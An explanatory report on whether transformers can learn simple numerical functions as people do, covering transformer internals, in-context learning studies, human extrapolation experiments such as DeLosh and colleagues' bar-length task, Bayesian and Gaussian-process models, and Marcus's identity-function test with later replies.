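# Can transformers learn simple functions as humans do, and what the tests show about the generality of the architecture

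## What it means to learn a function, and how a transformer does it

Function learning means working out from example pairs the rule that links inputs to outputs, then using it to predict the outputs for new inputs. Suppose 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 5. Most people will say 10 goes with 21, because they have settled on "double it and add one", or f(x) = 2x + 1. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades. More recently, machine-learning researchers have tested the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, on the same kind of problem. Functions are useful for these tests because the experimenter knows the exact right answer and can control the training data.

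But the two pairs do not determine the answer. For any number c, the function f(x) = 2x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through both points, since the last term vanishes at 1 and at 2. At x = 10 it gives 21 + 72c, which can be any number, depending on c. With c = 1 the function is x² − x + 3 and the answer is 93; with c = −1/4 the answer is 3. Anyone who says 21 is relying on a preference for straight lines that is not in the data. *Function estimation*, a study of hand-drawn functions, reports that people also learn straight lines more easily than curves. A learner's preference among the rules that fit the examples equally well is its inductive bias.

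In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths shows how much a learner's bias matters. He generated noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted a line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to them by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. The eighth-degree polynomial came closest to the points but would have predicted new ones worse than the quadratic, because it had also fitted the noise. Over 100 fresh samples of ten points each, the eighth-degree curves varied greatly from one sample to the next, while the lines varied little but were wrong on average. With 100 points per sample, the eighth-degree polynomial's extra flexibility did almost no harm. A learner's bias therefore matters most when there are very few examples, such as two.

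Predicting the output for 1.5, between the two example inputs, is interpolation, while predicting it for 10 is extrapolation. A wrong preference usually causes a much larger error in extrapolation. For example, the curve with c = 1 differs from the line by 0.25 at 1.5 and by 72 at 10.

For a neural network, the training distribution also matters. This is the range and frequency of the inputs and functions in its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the test data. An input can lie outside the range of the examples but inside the training distribution. If a network was trained on lines with inputs from −100 to 100, then 10 is an ordinary input for it, even when the examples stop at 2. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained their models on polynomials whose inputs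 and coefficients all lay between −1 and 1. For those models, the whole two-point problem is outside the training distribution, because the line's slope of 2 and the inputs 2 and 10 all lie outside that range.

### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Later versions differ in detail but share the same main parts. Suppose the input is the sequence 1, 3, 2, 5, 10 and the network has to predict what comes next.

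Each item first becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design). A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits, and looks up a learned vector for each. Networks built for function learning can skip the text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) feed in the numbers themselves and use a learned linear map to turn them into vectors of length 256. Segert and Cohen (2023) point out in *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* that shuffling the inputs of a basic transformer only shuffles its outputs in the same way. So that order matters, Vaswani and colleagues add to each vector a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that depends only on the item's place in the sequence.

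Then comes attention, the operation that lets one position draw information from others. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three new ones: a query q, a key k and a value v. For the position that holds the 10, the network compares its query with the key at every position j that it may draw on, and forms a weighted average of the values:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(zᵣ) and zⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

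Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and zⱼ is a score for how well the query matches key j. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network computes the weights aⱼ afresh for each input, using the same matrices every time. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices (the original transformer has eight heads per layer). In models that predict the next item, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero.

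After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. The transformer adds the output of attention, and then of the feed-forward network, to the vector that went into that step, so information from the input can pass through unchanged. These two steps make up one layer. The original translation model stacks six layers in each of its two halves, and the model of Garg and colleagues has twelve.

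Between these steps, the transformer normalises each vector. It usually subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result by learned factors. This keeps the numbers at a manageable size through many layers, but it also discards the vector's overall size, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) come out practically identical. This is harmless for most words but may not be for quantities. A normalisation just before the final step also limits how large a prediction can be.

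In the final step, the readout, a language model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and so produces "21" as text. A network built for function learning instead uses one more linear map to turn the vector into a single number.

The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error on the training data, a method called gradient descent.

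### Three experimental set-ups

Experimenters have asked whether a transformer can learn a function in three rather different ways.

One way to teach a transformer a function is single-function training. The experimenter picks a function, such as 2x + 1, trains the network on many of its input-output pairs, and then tests it on new inputs without showing it any examples alongside them. Everything the network has learned about the function is stored in its weights, so a different function requires a new round of training.

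In many-function training, each training sequence uses a different function. Garg and colleagues drew a random linear function and random inputs for each prompt, and arranged the input-output pairs as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, ending with a query input. The network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. They trained a model with 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and no text, then tested it on new functions with the weights fixed. In-context learning means doing a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Training slowly shapes a general procedure for using examples, and the network then uses the prompt to learn the particular function quickly.

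A lot of the disagreement over whether transformers "learn linear functions" comes from using different standards of success. Garg and colleagues count a class of functions as learned if the average error is small on prompts drawn from stated distributions of functions and inputs. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) call this ICL1 when the test prompts come from the same distributions as the training prompts. Their stricter notion, ICL2, requires the model to work out the parameters a and b of f(x) = ax + b from the pairs in the prompt. Naim, Bolte and Asher call the two notions in-distribution and distribution-independent in-context learning. They define the second by its predictions, which must be accurate on any input whenever the examples determine a function in the class. Two distinct points determine a line, so a learner that meets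 this standard and sees two points from f(x) = 2x + 1 would answer 2,001 for an input of 1,000 as reliably as it answers 21 for 10. Least squares meets this standard for lines.

The remaining set-up is to prompt a language model already trained on a huge body of text. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew functions at random, computed slightly noisy outputs for inputs between 0 and 29, and wrote up to 49 of the input-output pairs into a text prompt, followed by a new input. They mainly tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. This is also in-context learning, but nobody had trained these models specifically to continue lists of number pairs.

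The same model can generalise differently depending on whether new material goes into its weights or its prompt, so results from one set-up may not carry over to another. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, and then tested whether it could name the celebrity from the description. Accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model's weights, but close to perfect when the same descriptions were in the prompt.

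Fine-tuning sometimes works better than learning from the prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which strings of symbols follow an invented grammar. They measured whether a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the language used in training, and the two methods did equally well on other languages. The choice of symbols affected learning from the prompt but had little effect on fine-tuning. These results and those of Lampinen and colleagues can both be true, because the two studies used very different material and measures. Neither study concerns numerical functions directly, but together they make it unsafe to infer a model's in-context abilities from a single-function experiment, or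 the reverse.

The gap between many-function training and prompting comes from differences in how the models are trained and how they represent numbers. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) observe that small models like those Garg and colleagues built are trained on the same family of tasks they are tested on, in the same format. A language model is trained to predict the next word of natural text, and its ability to use examples emerges from that training. The small model receives the number 10 as a magnitude that scales a vector, while a language model receives it as one or more tokens and must also answer in tokens, so it can make some digit errors that the small model cannot.

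In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested both small transformers trained from scratch and pretrained language models on the same tasks, and found that the two kinds of model behaved differently. They conclude that a theory of language models has to account for data and training as well as architecture. A small model's failure on straight lines is therefore weak evidence about a large language model, and a large model's success is weak evidence about what a transformer trained only on number pairs would learn.

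### Representable and learnable

A transformer can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it, and can learn the function if training finds such a setting. Proofs tend to address representation, while experiments tend to address learning. A proof may give suitable weights without showing how training would find them, and training may fail in an experiment even though suitable weights exist.

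The standard example is parity, the function that indicates whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that transformers with layer normalisation can represent but consistently fail to learn. The gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn extends beyond parity. When Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of transformer ability with experiments, predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Many of the "easy" predictions relied on weights that a theorist had built by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find.

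Theorists have also shown how to set the weights of a simplified attention layer by hand so that one pass through it performs a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, which would be a sound way to fit a line. Shen and colleagues checked whether the weights of real models resemble this construction. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The result doesn't rule out some other arrangement of weights with the same effect, but it shows that a proof that a transformer could compute something is poor evidence that a trained one does.

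Whether a transformer learns a function also depends on how it is trained. After one run fails, another with a different training distribution, more steps or different initial weights may succeed, so a single failure shows only that the model did not learn the function in that run.

Both notions bear on architectural generality, the claim that one network design, with no parts built for a particular task, can learn any task given suitable training. The claim is weaker or stronger depending on what counts as suitable. Existing mathematical results do not settle it, because they concern what transformers can represent rather than what they learn. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that even a single attention layer with one head, after a suitable feed-forward step, can approximate any continuous function of a certain broad type, and that transformers with infinitely precise arithmetic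 can carry out any computation that a computer can. The approximation theorem also holds only on a bounded range of inputs. For example, it guarantees that some set of weights follows 2x + 1 as closely as one likes between −100 and 100, but not that those weights give the right answer at 1,000.

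## How people learn functions from examples

Psychologists had long measured which functions people learn quickly, but by the mid-1990s only three studies had tested what people predict outside the range of the examples they had seen. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel ran a larger and more systematic test in *Extrapolation* (1997), and later researchers have used their data to judge models of human function learning.

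### The bar-length experiment

Each of 108 Purdue University students saw a bar on a screen. The bar's length, between 0 and 100, stood for a dose of an unknown substance. The student filled a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal the dose would cause, and a third bar then showed the right answer. Tick marks every ten units let students read the lengths as numbers.

Each student completed 200 training trials with a single function. A third of the students learned the line y = 2.2x + 30, a third learned an exponential curve that climbs ever more slowly towards 200, and a third learned the quadratic y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which peaks at x = 50. All the training doses lay between 30 and 70. Some students saw 8 distinct doses 25 times each, while others saw 20 doses ten times or 50 doses four times. They were then tested without feedback on 45 new doses, with 15 inside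 the training range, 15 below it (from 1 to 29) and 15 above it (from 71 to 99). The closest transformer set-up is training on a single function, although a network that starts with random weights lacks the students' lifetime of experience with other relationships.

The students learned the line fastest and the quadratic slowest, but by the end of training the average error was about 2.4 units for all three functions. The error was 3.2 on new doses inside the training range, so interpolation was nearly as good as recall. Outside the range, the students' predictions followed the general shape of the function and went far beyond any output they had seen. But at both ends the predictions were consistently too low for the line and too high for the exponential and the quadratic. The number of distinct doses made no reliable difference.

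The errors on the quadratic were large. Of the 36 students who learned this function, 29 extrapolated at both ends. Their predictions averaged 63 at a dose of 1 and 81 at a dose of 99, where the true value is about 10, though some of them followed the arch almost perfectly. Five students extrapolated only at the low end, and two did not extrapolate at all and kept giving responses they had learned in training. These students' training and interpolation scores had not distinguished them from the others.

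In a second experiment, DeLosh and colleagues changed the story to plant hormones and plant height. They told 24 students to learn each pair but did not mention that the pairs were related. After only 60 training trials with a quadratic, the students extrapolated in much the same way, and their answers were again too high. People seem to extrapolate even when they aren't asked to look for a rule.

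### Rules, similarity and a hybrid

On one account, people learn an explicit rule. The learner has a family of formulas, such as the polynomials y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + …, and adjusts the coefficients until the formula fits the examples, perhaps trying a line before anything more complicated. A learner who has found the right coefficients can use them for any input, so the account predicts more accurate extrapolation than people show. When DeLosh and colleagues fitted a polynomial model to the end of the training data, it extrapolated the line and the quadratic perfectly, predicting 10 where people answered 81. A rival version that works with the logarithms of inputs and outputs did make errors, but some were in the wrong direction. For example, its predictions for the line were too high at the top end, where people's were too low.

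The other traditional account is association by similarity. DeLosh and colleagues tested a small neural network based on this idea, the associative-learning model (ALM). It has one node for every possible input and one for every possible output. A dose of 40 activates the node for 40 most strongly and its neighbours less, following a bell curve. The activation passes through weighted connections to the output nodes, and the response is the average of the output values, weighted by each node's activation. After feedback, the connection weights change in proportion to the error.

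The network works well between the examples. A dose of 45 activates what it has learned about nearby doses on both sides, and its response falls between the ones learned for those doses. For a dose of 99, however, it can only average the outputs it learned for doses up to 70, and a weighted average never lies outside the range of the values being averaged. ALM can respond slightly outside the trained range because feedback also activates neighbouring output nodes, but no parameter setting brought it close to people's responses. An attention head also produces a weighted average of values, but the limit does not carry over directly to transformers because later steps transform that average.

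DeLosh and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid, the extrapolation-association model or EXAM. It stores associations in the same way as ALM but uses them differently when it responds. It matches the new input X to a remembered training input Xᵢ, usually the closest, retrieves the outputs for Xᵢ and for the remembered inputs on either side of it, and moves along a straight line:

response = y(Xᵢ) + [y(Xᵢ₊₁) − y(Xᵢ₋₁)] / [Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₁] · (X − Xᵢ)

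At the edge of the training range, where there is no further neighbour, Xᵢ itself takes the missing neighbour's place.

A student who learned the quadratic from eight doses saw correct outputs of 194 and 178 for the two highest, 64 and 69.5. If the student remembers both pairs exactly and extends a straight line through them, the slope is (178 − 194)/(69.5 − 64), or about −2.9 per unit of dose. A dose of 99 is 29.5 units beyond the last example, so the prediction is 178 − 2.9 × 29.5, or about 92, which is far from the true value of 10 but fairly close to people's average prediction of 81. By symmetry, the line on the other side also gives 92 at a dose of 1, but people averaged 63 there. In both cases, people's average predictions were closer to the true curve than the straight-line predictions were. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) likewise describes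 people's average predictions for a quadratic as falling between the true function and straight lines through the nearest examples.

Extending a line also explains why the students overestimated both curves. The exponential and the quadratic both bend downwards, and a line through two points on such a curve runs above it everywhere outside those points. If a curve bends upwards, people who extend a line should underestimate it instead. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that people grossly underestimate exponential growth, whether they see it as a series of numbers or as a graph. When the growth was shown as numbers, only about a quarter of their subjects met the statistical norm.

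The students' underestimates of the straight line are harder to explain, because extending a line through two correct points on it gives exact answers. EXAM can produce the underestimates if it learns slowly and generalises broadly. Its responses start at zero and rise towards the correct values during training, but they rise more slowly for doses at the edges of the range, which have neighbours on one side only. Predictions beyond the range start from these edge values, so they are too low as well. But DeLosh and colleagues got this result by fitting the model's two parameters separately for each function. With the same parameters for all three functions, EXAM still overestimated the curves but continued the line perfectly straight. It matched people more closely than any of its rivals, though part of its success depends on the separate fitting.

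### Rules and similarity as one Bayesian method

Lucas and colleagues asked what the best predictions would be for a learner with certain expectations, rather than what steps people go through. The learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible function a probability before any examples arrive. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of functions that pass close to the examples and lower that of the others. Its prediction for a new input is the average of all the functions' values at that input, weighted by these revised probabilities.

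There are two ways to write down a prior over functions. The first uses rules. Suppose that every function has the form f(x) = b₀ + b₁x, and that b₀ and b₁ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It follows that the outputs at any two inputs x and x′ have a covariance of

K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′

which measures how strongly they vary together. The other way is to leave out the coefficients and start from this formula, called a kernel. A Gaussian process is a prior of this form: the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, and the kernel supplies the covariances. The kernel acts as a measure of similarity, since it determines how much an example at x should influence the prediction at x′. Both routes lead to exactly the same predictions. Lucas and colleagues show that the match is general. Any weighted sum of basic functions, with a normal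 prior on the weights, has a corresponding kernel, and any kernel corresponds to such a sum, though it may need infinitely many terms. Learning a rule and generalising by similarity are then two descriptions of one calculation.

The choice of kernel still matters a great deal. The radial kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/θ²), is a common one and makes the covariance depend only on the distance between the inputs. It favours smooth curves of any shape and behaves much like ALM. In the example from the start of the report, inputs 1 and 2 have outputs 3 and 5, and the linear kernel gives 21 for an input of 10. With the radial kernel and θ = 2, the covariance between the outputs at 2 and 10 is e⁻¹⁶, roughly one ten-millionth. The examples then carry almost no information about the output at 10, so the prediction falls back to the prior average of 0.

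To combine the strengths of both, Lucas and colleagues built a model with four kinds of function: lines with positive slope, lines with negative slope, quadratics, and smooth curves of any other shape. Their prior weights were in the proportions 8, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the probability of a rising line was about 88 per cent before any data.

The first test was whether the same functions are hard for the model and for people. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues had tentatively ranked functions by difficulty, based on earlier experiments. From easiest to hardest, the ranking was rising lines, other rising functions, falling functions, functions that change direction, and cyclic functions, which go up and down repeatedly. Over 13 experimental conditions, the four-part model's errors correlated at 0.89 with people's.

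This is weaker support than it looks, because Lucas and colleagues had the known order of difficulty in mind when they chose the prior weights, although they did not tune the weights to these data. The order also does little to distinguish the theories. Within single experiments, the average correlation with human errors was 0.96 for the four-part model and 0.99 for ALM, which can barely extrapolate.

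Extrapolation is a better test. On the data of DeLosh and colleagues, EXAM's predictions outside the training range correlated with people's at 0.999 for the line, 0.997 for the exponential and 0.961 for the quadratic. The four-part Gaussian process did about as well on the line (0.996) and slightly worse on the exponential (0.971), but reached only 0.513 on the quadratic. A later version, which can use different functions for different groups of points, raised the quadratic correlation to 0.957. All the Gaussian process models used one set of parameters throughout, which gave them less freedom than EXAM.

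Lucas and colleagues built the later version because people do not always learn a single function. They cite a study in which firefighters learned two relationships between wind, slope and the spread of a fire, one for ordinary forest fires and one for fires set deliberately to limit damage. In other experiments, people saw overlapping straight lines in data that one curve would have fitted.

According to *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021), Gaussian processes have since become the dominant framework for modelling human function learning, but their dependence on a hand-picked kernel is a limitation. There is also evidence that the framework doesn't fully describe how people learn functions. In *Maximum Entropy Function Learning*, Segert and Cohen (2022) showed 43 people irregular curves and asked them to choose the best of three continuations, which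 differed in roughness. People picked the one that matched the curve in 79 per cent of the trials. A simulated Gaussian process learner consistently chose continuations that were too smooth, even though Segert and Cohen gave it the exact kernel behind each curve. This happened because its average prediction is close to a flat line, and a smooth continuation strays less from that than a rough one does. Nine of the 43 people also consistently chose continuations that were too smooth.

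### What people expect, and what they can remember

The bias towards rising lines appears before people have learned anything. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people learning a curved function first give responses that a straight line fits best, then move towards the curve with training. The labels on the variables can shift this starting point. If the task is about price and quality, people expect a rising relationship and do worse when the true one falls, though they gradually adjust. The advantage of straight lines also depends partly on the scale of measurement. In an experiment where people learned to match movements to the durations of tones, lines were easier than curves only when the experimenters measured both quantities on a logarithmic scale.

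Another way to expose a bias is to pass a function down a chain of people. Each person learns from examples and makes predictions, which become the next person's examples. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment in which the chains began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Most chains drifted towards the line f(x) = x. Falling lines lasted longer than U-shapes or random points, which suggests that people find them plausible too. The participants had no reason to prefer any particular line, so the final functions came from their own expectations.

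The strength of such a bias depends on how much of the data people can keep in view. León Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, randomly assigned 322 people to learn a line, a quadratic or a periodic function from 40 training points and then predict 40 more beyond them. One group worked with bars, much as in the 1997 experiment. A second group saw points on a graph, but each point vanished after the person answered. A third group saw a graph on which all the training points stayed. With inputs and outputs scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.19 in each of the first two groups and 0.10 in the third. The graph format alone made no difference, so the improvement came from not having to remember the data.

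The true line in this experiment was 0.7x + 0.2, which is flatter than f(x) = x. When people could no longer see the points, their estimates tended to drift towards f(x) = x. A Bayesian model that used only the last five points showed the same drift, which fits the idea that people rely more on their expectations when they remember the examples poorly.

The periodic function was the hardest, with an average error of 0.24, against 0.14 for the quadratic and 0.11 for the line. For this function, the five-point model predicted mostly rising lines, but many people drew waves with the peaks and troughs in the wrong places, even when the points had disappeared. León Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people may remember the general character of a function better than its exact parameters. Average error cannot show this, because the right kind of wave drawn slightly out of step can have as large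 an error as a straight line.

People can continue some quite awkward functions when they can see all the data at once. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) asked 40 people to extend a sawtooth and a step function from a short stretch on a graph. Some people continued the pattern convincingly and others did not. Gaussian processes trained on the same data did poorly, and one with a flexible kernel soon fell back to its average on the sawtooth. In another experiment, 20 people extrapolated a series of functions drawn from the same Gaussian process. By the end they were more confident and had a better idea of how much such functions vary. Their inductive bias had changed within one short session, which is a small human counterpart to training a model on many functions.

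### People who memorise and people who find a rule

Most of the figures so far are averages, and Wilson and colleagues object that averaging removes much of the structure in people's responses. Some differences between people seem to last. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (2014), McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues argued that some learners mainly memorise the examples and their answers, while others look for the regularity behind them. They trained people on a V-shaped function, using only inputs near the bottom of the V, where all the outputs are low. Everyone could interpolate. Outside the training range, some people gave higher and higher answers, as the V requires, and the researchers called them rule learners. The exemplar learners stayed within the range of outputs they had already seen, like the two students in 1997 who never extrapolated from the quadratic.

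People's approach to the V-shaped function also predicted how they handled a different concept-learning task. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) also reviews studies of university courses in biology and chemistry. Rule learners and exemplar learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already met, but rule learners did better on questions that required applying that material to something new.

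Better working memory may explain why some people learn rules, since finding a rule means holding several examples in mind at once, but the evidence is mixed. McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners had more working memory. Herzog and Goldwater gave people five tasks that separate the two strategies and three tests of working memory, and found a common tendency behind the strategy tasks that was unrelated to working memory. They do not regard this tendency as a fixed trait, because a simple instruction to compare examples can help people find rules, and some people change strategy partway through a task.

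Someone who extrapolates a function flatly may still have learned its rule. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, showed 511 people the numbers of bacteria in cultures that declined faster and faster. The participants saw eight values with feedback, predicted the next five, and chose which of six graphs best matched the process. More than a third of those whose predictions would have marked them as exemplar learners picked the graph with the correct shape and slope. A second experiment ruled out lucky guesses. These people apparently understood how the process behaved but could not, or did not, turn that into accurate numbers. Similarly, a neural network that extrapolates wrongly has failed to apply the rule but may still have some trace of it.

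The human benchmark is therefore biased and varied, and learning as humans do is different from learning the correct function. For the 1997 quadratic at a dose of 99, the correct answer is 10, and a few people came close to it. An answer of 81 matches the average of the people who extrapolated at both ends, and an answer of about 178 matches someone who had memorised the examples. A transformer could resemble some of the students by giving any of these answers.

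## Copying a number: the identity function

The identity function, f(x) = x, returns its input unchanged. It became a standard test of neural networks in the late 1990s, when the networks of the time failed to learn it from examples that people find easy. None of those networks was a transformer, but the later tests of transformers grew out of the same problem.

### Marcus's test

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, presented a list of five-digit binary numbers, each paired with itself: 00010 with 00010, 01100 with 01100, 11110 with 11110. All the numbers on the list are even, so they end in 0. Marcus reports that adults asked what goes with 11111 consistently answer 11111, though he had tested them only informally. The examples fit another rule equally well, "copy the first four digits and write 0", which gives 11110, so the human answer depends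 on an inductive bias, as it did with the two points at the start of this report.

Marcus then trained feed-forward networks on a ten-digit version of the task. In these networks, signals pass from input units through hidden units to output units. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, it answered 1111111111 with 1111111110. He varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, but the network still did not copy odd numbers.

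There is more careful evidence that people generalise sameness to new items. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. They then heard sentences made of new syllables, and looked longer at a flashing light when the sentence broke the familiar pattern. Noticing a repetition is easier than producing a copy, so this supports the informal result on adults only indirectly.

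### Why the network fails

The failure is easiest to see in a network with five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, yⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ. After each example, gradient descent changes every weight by

Δwⱼᵢ = η(tⱼ − yⱼ)xᵢ

where η is the learning rate, tⱼ is the correct value of output j, and the difference in brackets is the error. (Marcus's networks had an additional factor in the error term, which makes no difference to the argument.)

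The last input, x₅, is always 0 in the training data. Each of the five weights from x₅ changes by η times the error times 0, so they all keep their random starting values, which are usually small. The last target, t₅, is also always 0, so training pushes the weights from the first four inputs to the last output towards 0. The first four outputs learn to copy the corresponding inputs.

Now give the network 01011, the number 11. The last output is

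y₅ = w₅₁·0 + w₅₂·1 + w₅₃·0 + w₅₄·1 + w₅₅·1 ≈ w₅₅

which is still close to 0. The untrained weights also shift the other four outputs slightly, but not enough to change a digit. The network answers 01010, or 10.

Training on more even numbers would not help, because each one leaves w₅₅ unchanged. The network could represent the function with w₅₅ = 1, but nothing in the data moves the weight there. Adding hidden layers does not solve the problem either, because the last input still has no effect on training and the last output's target is still always 0. Marcus also points out that the standard training method adjusts the weights feeding each output according to that output's own error, so training the other outputs to copy does not teach the last one to do so.

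To address the objection that people have seen many odd numbers before and the network has not, Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then taught it to reverse the string of digits using only even numbers. It did not reverse odd numbers correctly. Its training had included many examples that used the input for the last digit, but none that connected this input with reversal.

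He ran a similar test with words on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", the network had to complete "a blicket is a". Depending on its random starting weights, it produced a familiar word such as "rose" or no word at all, but never "blicket". Transformers have more trouble with this version, in which the symbol is new, than with the one in which a familiar digit appears in a new place.

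### The same test with a single quantity

A network can also receive a number as a single quantity in one input unit, rather than as digits. Marcus himself notes that a network with one input, one output and no curved functions in between learns the identity function easily. It can compute only functions of the form f(x) = mx + b, so once training has found m = 1 and b = 0, it copies every number. The same restriction prevents it from learning an irregular mapping, such as a telephone directory.

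Ordinary networks also have to handle irregular mappings, so they include non-linear activation functions between layers. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, tested how these functions affect a network's ability to learn the identity function. Their networks had three hidden layers of eight units each and had to output the same number they were given. For each of several activation functions, they trained 100 networks on numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20 and averaged the errors. The networks did well inside the training range, but the error rose steeply on both sides of it.

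The size of the error depended on how sharply the activation function bends. It was largest for functions such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of eight such outputs has a fixed maximum, so a network built from them can follow the line f(x) = x only over a limited range before it flattens out. The error was smaller with PReLU, which consists of two straight pieces whose slopes can become nearly equal in training. Even these networks did not learn to copy numbers outside the training range, although weights that would do so existed. Trask and colleagues then designed special units for arithmetic.

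The networks failed the two tests for different reasons. In the binary test, one input never varied during training. In the scalar test, the only input did vary, but the training examples did not determine what the network should do beyond 5, and its nonlinear components made it unlikely to continue the straight line.

### The replies to Marcus

Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) found the binary task "surprisingly easy" to solve in *Extrapolation in NLP*. Their plain one-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, and each of four changes reduced the error to less than 0.0001.

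The simplest change was to swap the code, so that the network receives a 0 for the digit 1 and a 1 for the digit 0. The last input is then always 1 in training, so its weights change. Because the network has no constant term, it can produce a 1 in the last place every time only by copying the last input. Mitchell and colleagues call this a cheap hack, as it would fail if more than one digit were fixed. Another change was to require the weight matrix to be orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the first four columns copy the first four digits, the last column has to copy the fifth, apart from a possible minus sign, which they removed by taking absolute values.

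The other two are more general. One converts the binary digits into a single quantity and fits a straight line, which works for numbers of any size but, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, avoids the original difficulty. The other uses convolution, a standard technique from image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at every position, known as weight sharing. The weights trained to copy the first four digits also copy the fifth, so the network can copy a 1 there even though no training example had a 1 in that position.

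In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) later compared two one-layer networks that differed only in weight sharing. Over 100 training runs with different starting weights, the convolutional network got all the odd numbers right and the ordinary one got 12 per cent right. This fits the derivation above. They counted any output above 0.5 as 1, so the ordinary network should produce the last 1 only in runs where w₅₅ happened to start high enough.

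Mitchell and Bowers also question whether the original test was fair. Recognizing a function as the identity requires knowing which output corresponds to which input. People see at once that both sides are strings of digits and that the first digit on the left belongs with the first on the right. A fully connected network, in which every input feeds every output, has no such information. Shuffling the output positions and replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols, so that !h\*7@ goes with 8j?:y, would leave the problem essentially unchanged for the network, but people would then find it hard to guess the answer for a symbol they had not seen.

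This is a good reason not to call the network's answer a mistake, and Marcus had already agreed that the answer was a reasonable induction from the data. But the plain network still fails as a model of people, who do notice the correspondence. The convolutional result refutes any extension of his argument to neural networks in general, because his proof assumes that each weight learns independently, which isn't true when weights are shared. However, the designer chose to share the weights because copying works the same way at every position. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) accepts that people can devise many solutions to this one problem and that success depends on how the problem is represented, but he maintains that failures of this kind are widespread.

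Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved how much depends on the representation. Suppose a learner sees two-letter words, rated 1 if the letters match (AA, GG) and 0 if they differ (AG, LM), and no word contains Y or Z. Should it rate YY above YZ? Let τ be the operation that exchanges Y and Z in the second place of a word and changes nothing else, and let L(D, w) be the rating that the learner gives to word w after training on data D. Assume that the learner has no built-in reason to treat the two letters differently, so that making the exchange in both the training data and the test word leaves the rating as it was. Since the training data contain neither letter, τ(D) = D. It follows that

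L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY)

and the learner cannot tell the two words apart.

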